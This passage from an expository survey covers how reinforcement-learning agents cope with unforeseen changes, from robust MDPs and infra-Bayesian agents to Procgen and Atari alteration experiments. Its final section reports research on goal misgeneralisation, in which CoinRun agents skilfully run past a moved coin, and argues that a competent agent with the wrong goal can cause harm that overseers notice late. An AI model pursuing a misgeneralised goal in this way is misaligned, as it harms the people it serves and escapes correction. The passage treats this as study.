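If we ignore the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long has a limit on the total loss only 10 times as high, so the limit on the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every pair of settings differs noticeably in the result of at least one action, the total loss grows more slowly still, with the cube of the logarithm of H. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a condition, no policy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √H.

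Memory is as important here as in the guessing game. A robot whose feet have slipped twice can infer that friction is low and shorten its stride, but only if its policy keeps some record of the slips. Chen and colleagues use this idea in their proof. They construct a policy that experiments to identify its setting, or at least to learn enough to act well in it, and that loses at most C points under any setting. The policy from domain randomisation has the best average, so its losses over all M settings add up to at most MC. In the worst case, all of that loss falls on the setting that matches reality.

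The robot can experiment safely only if it can recover from its mistakes, and the assumption about D ensures that it can. Without that assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which makes the guarantee worthless.

In practice, simulators vary friction and similar settings continuously, so the chance of sampling the real value exactly is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace M with a measure of the simulator's complexity and divide by the probability of sampling a setting close to reality. They also require the policy's return to change smoothly near the real setting. Because of the division, widening the ranges of the settings can raise the limit on the loss, even though it makes the ranges more likely to include reality. Suppose a designer varies ten settings uniformly and doubles the range of each. If reality was already inside the ranges, the share of training spent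 close to it falls by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰). The limit on the loss rises about as much, though the actual loss need not.

This theory covers an untried friction value if it lies within the simulator's range. But if the simulator has no cables, the theorems give no limit on the loss when a loose cable catches the robot's leg. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) goes slightly beyond the training contexts. Its method approximates the changes in rewards and transitions near a training context as linear, and uses this approximation to generate data for neighbouring contexts. A designer could use the method to prepare a robot for a slightly heavier load than any it has carried, but it would not prepare the robot for the cable.

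### What an agent that copes with change must have learned

Another approach is to ask what an agent must have learned to do well under a large set of changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that it must have learned a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model can be used to predict what will happen when somebody interferes with one of the variables.

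The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. The following example is invented, but its arithmetic comes from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a road will be icy. Frost makes the road icy with probability 0.7, but the researcher does not know this. She tells the agent that there will be frost with probability q, and that otherwise a lorry will salt the road and prevent any ice. The chance of ice is then 0.7q, so the best agent predicts ice only if 0.7q is more than one half, which means q is more than 5/7. The researcher varies q until the prediction changes, then divides 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7. If she repeats the procedure with the frost prevented and gets a different probability, she knows that frost affects ice.

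Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, someone who knows the agent's best policy under every change to the task's variables can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the outcome. If the agent falls slightly short of the best return, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for any such change.

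Causal knowledge of this kind is hard to get from passive observation. An agent may know exactly how often two things occur together without knowing which causes the other. Richens and Everitt point out that many transfer problems therefore contain a hidden causal discovery problem. Even an agent that has learned the exact effect of its actions in training may lack the causal knowledge it needs elsewhere.

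Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The system has learned exactly how each treatment works in patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree on everything in the training data. Their equations imply that A succeeds in 80% of the new patients and B in 20% under one model, but A succeeds in 40% and B in 80% under the other. Nobody can tell from the data which model the system has learned, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose. Because blood pressure was already a known variable, the system can go wrong here without meeting anything unforeseen.

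Richens and Everitt's theorems cover changes that act directly on a variable, for example by fixing its value, shifting it or adding noise. They assume that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decisions do not affect the environment. The second assumption holds for an agent that labels pictures but not for one that drives a car. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, so their version applies to a factory robot that moves around and alters the things it handles. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with agents that do not know what has changed. Its agent keeps probabilities for both its present state and the kind of change that has occurred, and standard planning methods still work on these combined beliefs. The agent must still be given the causal model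 on which the changes act.

Richens and Everitt note that a change to the set of variables does not fit naturally into their framework. If a model of traffic has variables for the speed and number of bicycles, the theorems cover faster bicycles and more of them. The first electric scooter would need a new variable, or at least a new value for an old one. A theorist could include scooters in the model from the start, since the agent does not have to know what the model contains. But the theorem would then assume that the agent copes with changes to scooters, which is what the designer wants to find out. The designer can more safely conclude that an agent that has not learned the causal structure of its environment will do badly under at least some changes to the listed variables.

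### New goals in an unchanged world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that receive new goals in a familiar environment. Here, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The researchers extract these estimates by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. A delivery robot, for example, might have to choose between "call the lift 100 times and have it arrive at most 60 times" and "call it 100 times and have it arrive more than 60 times". An observer can estimate how reliable the lift is by varying the number 60 and noting when the robot's choice changes.

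Suppose that the agent can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some transition is P, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 10%, the estimate of a 50% chance is accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be almost five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare transitions at all. An agent can therefore pass demanding tests and still know nothing about some rare event that could happen in its environment.

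The result applies to all goals up to a certain complexity in one environment, which must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. It can cover a goal nobody has listed, since such a goal may combine familiar states in a new order, but it doesn't cover new kinds of states. Richens and colleagues also show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, an agent that knows how frost and ice vary from day to day can plan perfectly without knowing whether, on a given day, frost causes ice or ice causes frost.

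Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and showed that it holds even when agents succeed at far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required agents to do well on average rather than at every goal. He also proved that an agent that sees only part of its environment can do this only if its memory distinguishes past experiences that call for different predictions. This supports what Ghosh and Chen and their colleagues found about memory.

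Both papers still fix the states and actions in advance. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between internal states that its goals never test. If none of a car's training goals depended on whether the object ahead was a bicycle or a scooter, the car can satisfy every condition in these theorems without representing the difference.

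## Choosing without probabilities

An engineer who knows that some American drivers roll through four-way stops, but not how many, can still choose between two driving policies. She can list the kinds of traffic the car might meet, work out how each policy would do in each, and apply a decision rule that needs no probabilities. The two best-known such rules can disagree. Suppose policy A earns 1 point in either of two worlds, while policy B earns 0.9 points in the first and 10 in the second. A policy's regret in a world is how far its score falls below the best score any available policy earns there.

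| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Worst result | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Maximin chooses A, the policy with the best worst result, while minimax regret chooses B, the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Maximin looks foolish here because it gives up a possible 9 points to avoid losing a tenth of a point. Someone maximising expected return would choose A only if she thought world 1 was more than 98.9% likely. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst result is a fatal crash.

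Minimax regret, which researchers also use to generate training levels, has a different fault, which is that adding a policy can reverse its ranking of two others. Suppose the engineer adds a policy C that earns 20 points in world 1 and loses 10 in world 2. The best result in world 1 is now 20, so the largest regrets become 19 for A, 19.1 for B and 20 for C. The rule now selects A instead of B, although neither policy has changed and C ranks last.

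Both rules need a list of the worlds, but not weights for them. If A crashes in a third world and B does not, both rules select B. An engineer who has not thought of that world will draw up the table above and, using maximin, choose A.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

A driving policy makes thousands of choices in a row, so the engineer needs a version of maximin that looks ahead. The usual tool for looking ahead is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value V(s) of a state as the highest return that an agent can expect from that state onwards:

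V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the agent adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′, and averages this sum over all possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities P. It then takes the action with the highest average. Engineers usually have to estimate P from limited records, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates.

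In a robust Markov decision process, the designer supplies a set P(s, a) of plausible distributions for each state and action, and the agent assumes the worst one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the highest return the agent can guarantee then satisfies a worst-case version of the equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

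Suppose a car on a wet road can keep its speed, which earns 20 points, or slow down, which earns 2 and rules out a skid. The state after a safe stretch is worth 100 points and the state after a skid is worth −900. Ignoring the discount, a 1% chance of skidding makes keeping speed worth 110 points (20 + 99 − 9), against 102 for slowing down. If the records are also compatible with a 3% chance, the worst case for keeping speed is 90 points, so the robust policy slows down.

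The robust policy slows the car down once the set includes skid probabilities above 1.8%. If the engineer ends the set at 1.5% when the true probability is 3%, the car keeps its speed and averages 90 points instead of 102. If she ends it at 3% when the true probability is 1%, the car slows down and averages 102 points instead of 110. A set that allowed a 50% chance of skidding on every road would make the car crawl everywhere. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments from 2003 in which this kind of extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

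Statistics can help a designer choose the width of the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the robust policy is at least as likely to achieve its guaranteed return as the set is to contain the true model. A designer who wants 95% reliability can therefore build a 95% confidence set from her records. Iyengar tried this on randomly generated problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. If the estimated probabilities were exactly right, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one. In the worst case within the set, it earned more than 2.5 times as much. The two policies differed in only a few states, and Iyengar called the experiments preliminary.

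The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving every probability its own separate interval can produce very conservative policies. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an ordinary policy had a worst-case return of 35.6 under one kind of set and 31.5 under a more conservative kind. A policy optimised for the more conservative set had a worst-case return of 38.7 under that set, though its return may be lower in other plausible worlds.

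### Events missing from the record

A confidence set built from data can exclude an event because it has not happened yet. The set in Iyengar's stopping experiment contains every distribution within a certain relative entropy of the observed frequencies. Relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to an outcome that never occurred in the data, so the set excludes all such distributions. After 1,000 recorded trips without a skid, even the worst case in such a set contains no skids.

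Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a likelihood set, which contains every distribution that makes the recorded data reasonably probable. With the usual 95% threshold, this set would allow a skid probability of up to about 0.2% after the same 1,000 trips. It can therefore cover a skid even if none has ever happened, as long as the designer included "skid" among the possible states.

In *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, Li, Fei and Fei (2025) apply worst-case reasoning to systems that change continuously and have unknown volatility. They suggest estimating the range of volatility by splitting past data into batches and taking the smallest and largest variance. A financial crisis more volatile than any past batch would fall outside that range.

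Cohen and Hutter object more broadly that robust Markov decision processes assume the designer has roughly accurate probabilities for every state, including the failures the policy is supposed to avoid. She can get those probabilities only by observing the failures.

### What a worst-case policy cannot learn

Iyengar's equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst-case probabilities for one state and action place no limit on those for any other. Grand-Clément gives an example where this assumption does not hold. In a simplified version, a robot has two buttons and does not know which one always earns a point and which earns nothing. Without memory, it can do no better than press at random every time, but with memory it can try one button at random and then use whichever earns the point. With a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises its guaranteed expected return from 5 points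 to 9.5.

Under Iyengar's assumption, the set must also include a world in which both buttons earn nothing. The guaranteed return is then zero whatever the robot does, so memory cannot raise it. Iyengar proved that, under this assumption, a policy that uses only the current state (and, over a fixed horizon, the time) can achieve the best worst-case return. If a car had already skidded twice that morning, such a policy would not slow it down in response unless the designer had included earlier skids in the state. Ghosh and Chen and their colleagues found that agents need this kind of memory to adapt to an unfamiliar world.

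Designers accept rectangularity because the problem is much harder without it. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even calculating a fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. With rectangularity and a suitable set, Iyengar's worst-case calculation took only about twice as long as the ordinary one. Most of this research uses maximin, but *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses regret instead.

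### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines maximin with learning. Its agents use probabilities where they have grounds for them and assume the worst where they do not. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working version for simple repeated choices in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

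A Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of evaluators, each made up of a distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If a policy's return is f, an evaluator gives it the value

λE(f) + b

where E(f) is the expected return under μ. The agent begins with λ = 1 and b = 0, so each evaluator simply gives the policy's expected return in one possible world. The lowest of these values is the policy's lower expectation, and the agent chooses the policy whose lower expectation is highest. An agent with a single evaluator behaves like an ordinary Bayesian, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four test problems.

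The offset comes into use when the agent observes something. Suppose a delivery robot is serving one of two customers and has no probabilities for which one it is. The sociable customer likes to receive parcels in person, and the private one hates being disturbed. There is a 50% chance that a bridge on the way is open. If it is open, the robot hands over the parcel, which earns 10 points with the sociable customer and 0 with the private one. If it is closed, the robot can return the parcel to the depot, which earns 4 points with either customer, or leave it with a neighbour, which earns 0 with the sociable customer and 6 with the private one.

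| When the robot evaluates | If the bridge is closed | Sociable | Private | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before setting out | Return to depot | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Before setting out | Leave with neighbour | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| At the closed bridge, without offsets | Return to depot | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| At the closed bridge, without offsets | Leave with neighbour | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| At the closed bridge, with offsets | Return to depot | 14 | 4 | 4 |
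| At the closed bridge, with offsets | Leave with neighbour | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Before setting out, the robot plans to use the neighbour. If it then finds the bridge closed and considers only what can still happen, it abandons this plan and returns the parcel. The infra-Bayesian update prevents the reversal by carrying forward the value of the branch that the observation has ruled out. An open bridge would have contributed 5 points (half of 10) with the sociable customer and nothing with the private one, so these figures become the offsets. The agent then rescales all the evaluators together, which in this case doubles every value. In symbols, the update before rescaling is

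(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, g is the return, and μ(…) stands for an expected value under μ.

The robot now keeps to its plan because it still counts the 10 points that the sociable customer might have given it. An agent that ignores points it can no longer earn will sometimes drop its plans even though it has learned nothing that it had not allowed for. Some people will still find it perverse to count these points, since the bridge is closed and the robot can't earn them.

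The framework can also represent worlds that respond to the policy, such as traffic in which drivers have learned that driverless cars always give way. Aryal and colleagues tested this with Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The researchers told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent took the closed box alone whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which was the most profitable policy.

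### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues compared infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms with unknown payoffs. One of two arms pays a point 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, pulling the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported results are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of that arm.

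Both agents assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm gave more reward. The Bayesian agent also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether it was. Regret in the table is the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
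|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 points of regret on average, so a median regret of 9.6 means one pull. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times in its median run. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the rate in the table, so this agent probably kept pulling the trapped arm until its first catastrophe.

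A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds, and even a rough prior would probably have been enough. Once the agent knows which arm gives rewards more often, each pull of that arm gains 0.4 points in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. The agent will therefore avoid that arm if it assigns the risky world a probability above 4%.

When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, which means that it chose the lower-reward arm on 99 of 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent fell into the trap in some of the rare risky worlds, but this would add only about 6 points to its average regret.

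In another experiment, the agents' only information was that one arm gave a reward between 30% and 70% of the time, the other did so between 40% and 80% of the time, and these rates could change at every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it at least 0.4 points a pull on average. It would have stayed with that arm even if the first had given more rewards for a long time, because an adversary could have been setting the rates to lure it into switching. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that each assigned probability 1 to one extreme pair of rates. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

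The researchers had put the trap on both agents' lists. An infra-Bayesian agent whose evaluators covered only safe worlds would have pulled the trapped arm as readily as the misled Bayesian. Like maximin and robust Markov decision processes, the method handles possibilities to which nobody can assign probabilities, but it doesn't protect against possibilities missing from the list. So far it works only for small problems, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

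### When the list of states grows

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, let an agent discover states missing from its list. The agent keeps a table with the estimated value of each action in each state it knows. When it reaches a state not in the table, it chooses the action with the highest average value over all the known states. After the episode, it adds the new state to the table, using each action's average as its starting value, and revises these values with experience.

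Suppose a car's designer lists three situations, and the car chooses the action with the highest average value across them. Carrying on is worth 9 points on a clear road, 1 with a pedestrian ahead and 2 at a red light, an average of 4. Braking is worth 5, 7 and 6, an average of 6, so the car will brake when it meets its first electric scooter. But if the designer had listed clear roads by day, by night and in rain as three situations with the same values, the averages would be 6 for carrying on and 5.6 for braking. The car would then carry on, although the longer list contains no more information about scooters.

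Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret, which here means its total shortfall from the best policy over the whole of training. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

ignoring constants and logarithms. The limit grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The last term is the extra cost of starting with an incomplete list. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as comparable with the best algorithms that know every state from the start. That is true of how the limit grows with T, but the limits match in size only if the number of actions is at least H times the number of states. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the last term is about 14 times the first. The formula then stays above the largest possible loss until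 about two million episodes.

The proof needs what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, which requires that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state. They compare the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet for places that are mostly worse. The condition ensures that the agent's starting value for an undiscovered state is an overestimate, which encourages exploration. It sets no lower limit on the state's actual value, so the agent will start by treating even a fatal state as average.

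The agent can recover from this mistake because every episode starts again from the same state. The proof also assumes that any action in any state has at least a small chance of leading to any other state. With high probability, the agent then discovers every state within the first √T episodes, which is the first thousand out of a million. A crash in episode 12 adds one bad result to the total, and the agent avoids repeating it in episode 13. Zero-shot transfer allows no such practice, so a car that meets its first scooter on a public road has to act well the first time. The regret limit does not apply to any single episode.

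The method handles unlisted states, because the agent starts without them and needs no probability for them. But the agent recognises a new state only because each state has its own label. Camera images have no such labels, and an unfamiliar object can look just like a familiar one, as with Lehman and colleagues' unknown mushroom.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that should avoid causing disasters, even ones its designers have never thought of. It assigns prior probabilities to a very large collection of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it selects the most probable models, in order, until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

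An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before each action, the agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would earn. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case return is zero, the lowest possible value.

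Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, although one action earns twice as much as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

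Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a model that agrees with the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation made before E can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays among those that the agent takes seriously, and any action that brings about E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent will choose some other action or hand over to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E before the mentor does is at least

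1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is the prior probability of the model with the disaster divided by w.

Nobody has to list E, because the collection contains every program within certain time and memory limits, and so includes a disaster model for every event such a program can recognise. The first scooter could be such an event. Every action the car might take after seeing it would then have a worst-case return of zero, so the car would hand control to its mentor. This is the only rule described here that guarantees anything about the first encounter with something the designer never listed.

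The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, the designer needs a β of 99.99999% to be 99% sure that the agent will not cause E. She can use a lower β if she lets the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent gives the true model more weight when it starts. The collection must also contain the true model, and a collection large enough to make this plausible is too large for any computer to search. The agent is guaranteed to match the mentor's performance only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

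The agent also treats harmless novelties like dangerous ones, because it cannot tell them apart in advance. A sufficiently pessimistic agent that had driven only in London would leave its first four-way stop and its first right turn on a red light to the safety driver. If the agent met an unfamiliar object on a motorway, the safety driver would have to take over within a second or two.

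## Experiments that change a familiar game

Video games are a good place to find out what trained policies do in unfamiliar situations, because an experimenter can alter one part of a game and leave the rest alone. If a driving policy trained in Britain does badly in Phoenix, it may have memorised British roads, relied on a cue that Phoenix lacks, met traffic that moves differently, or learned the wrong goal. In a game, an experimenter can often tell such causes apart.

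### New levels of the same game

An agent tested only on its training levels can score well by memorising them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by using a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from one of about four billion seed numbers, so agents can train on some levels and be tested on others. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and repeated the experiment with randomly generated mazes. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

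| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new ones. Reducing that gap to less than two percentage points took about 4,000 levels in CoinRun and about 64,000 in the mazes, where the agent saw only the cells around it and had to remember where it had been. A smaller network trained on the same 4,000 CoinRun levels solved 78% of new levels, compared with 96% for the larger one.

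The rules and the goal were the same in training and testing, so the gap reflects how much the agents' play depended on the particular levels they had trained on. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found similar gaps in most of Procgen's 16 games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close them. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly like the sequence in an Atari game. In most games these agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

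An agent can have a small gap between its scores on training levels and new levels because it plays both poorly. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compared agents with a player that presses buttons at random. After brief training on 200 levels of the game Heist, agents scored 2.9 on new levels, no better than the random player's 3.2. Longer training raised their score on the training levels to about twice the random player's but did not improve their score on new levels, as one would expect if they were memorising layouts.

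In another game, Miner, the result depended on how the agent chose actions from its policy. On new levels, it scored five times as much as the random player when it drew each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, but only half the random player's score when it always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that in the second case the agent may have kept repeating a move that had failed, as the agent did in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game.

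Variety in training also helps outside games. In *Agent-World* (2026), language-model agents that use software tools averaged 18.4% on four sets of test tasks before training in any of the paper's environments and 38.5% after training in 1,978 of them. The gains were smaller beyond 500 environments. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO policies trained on one version of a simulated physics task scored low on unseen versions, and that training on several versions helped.

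### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games that agents had mastered, mostly to make them easier. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers overwrote values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player, and in Frostbite they lined up the drifting ice blocks and held them still. In Space Invaders they moved the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels.

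About 130 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Their average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents did worse in most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of those that learned from the screen image, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

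These figures exaggerate how often agents fail, because the researchers picked alterations that they expected people to handle well and that most agents handled badly. Over a wider set of about 30 alterations, IMPALA's average score fell but stayed above an expert human player's. People also played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of their improvement. But a lack of practice hardly explains why an agent that can cross a busy road does worse when the cars stop.

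Blüml and colleagues blame shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right action in training without being the reason for it. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Some of the same researchers had found agents doing this in earlier work. In one altered version, the opponent freezes while the ball travels towards the agent, which makes the cue misleading even though the ball is still visible.

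### Mixed results in 2026

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they could change the rules and graphics. They trained PPO agents on the normal versions of 15 of these games, and the agents scored lower under most of the changes. In several games, agents that learned from the image failed when only the characters were redrawn.

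Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They tested PPO agents on one alteration of each of ten games, and the agents that learned from the image lost only 7% of their score. Other agents received a list of objects and their positions instead. These agents lost 30% or 62%, depending on the type of network, when positions were measured from a fixed point on the screen, but only 4% or 7% when positions were measured from the player's own character.

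The table gives average scores before and after five changes. Both columns for agents with object positions refer to the simpler type of network.

| Change | Image | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent hidden | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → 18 |
| Breakout: gravity added | 205 → 185 | 131 → 155 | 193 → 213 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: second maze | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,643 → 241 |
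| Freeway: cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 |
| Pong: picture shifted | 17 → −19 | 18 → −9 | 18 → 18 |

Hiding the opponent in Pong removes a cue without changing how the ball moves. The agent with absolute positions went from winning easily to losing almost every point, which fits the shortcut explanation. The agent that learned from the image was unaffected, so agents do not always learn this shortcut. Adding gravity to Breakout changes the dynamics, but it made little difference to any of the three agents. All three failed in the second maze of Ms. Pac-Man, which is consistent with their having memorised routes through the first. The Freeway result is harder to interpret. An agent may have failed when the cars were stationary because it had timed its crossing by their movement, or simply because it had never seen a road full of stationary cars in training.

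The 7% figure is an average over the middle half of the results, so it gives little weight to the worst games, such as Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, where the image-based agents' average score fell from 285 to 46.

Image-based agents lost 88% of their score when the picture was shifted slightly within the frame, across the ten games in which the researchers could do this, even though the shift changes neither the rules nor the objects' positions relative to one another. An agent that receives relative positions gets the same input after the shift, so the shift cannot affect its policy. It has this advantage because a designer realised that position on the screen should not matter, and it did no better than the others in the new maze.

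General-purpose models might avoid these failures because they aren't trained on a single version of a single game, but so far they have been weaker players even at games that haven't been changed. In *AtariBench* (2026), PPO agents, each trained on one game, ranked first in 14 of 16 unaltered games, ahead of models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

### The coin that moved

An agent can keep its skill in a new situation and still fail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin at the right end of every level, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. During training, reaching the end had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

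The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures can produce the same low score, but they need different remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels, far more than agents need to cope with new layouts. It collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 56%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins by running into them on its way through the level.

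An agent can learn which of the two goals is the right one if the coin moves between training levels, but not from more layouts with the coin in the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where agents that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner kept using its location as a guide until the training region was quite large.

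Langosco and colleagues consider a competent agent with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents. This difference is smaller for a car, since accidents can kill. But a car with the wrong goal may drive smoothly for some time before anyone notices, while a car that has lost its competence will probably stop or swerve, which a safety driver can see.

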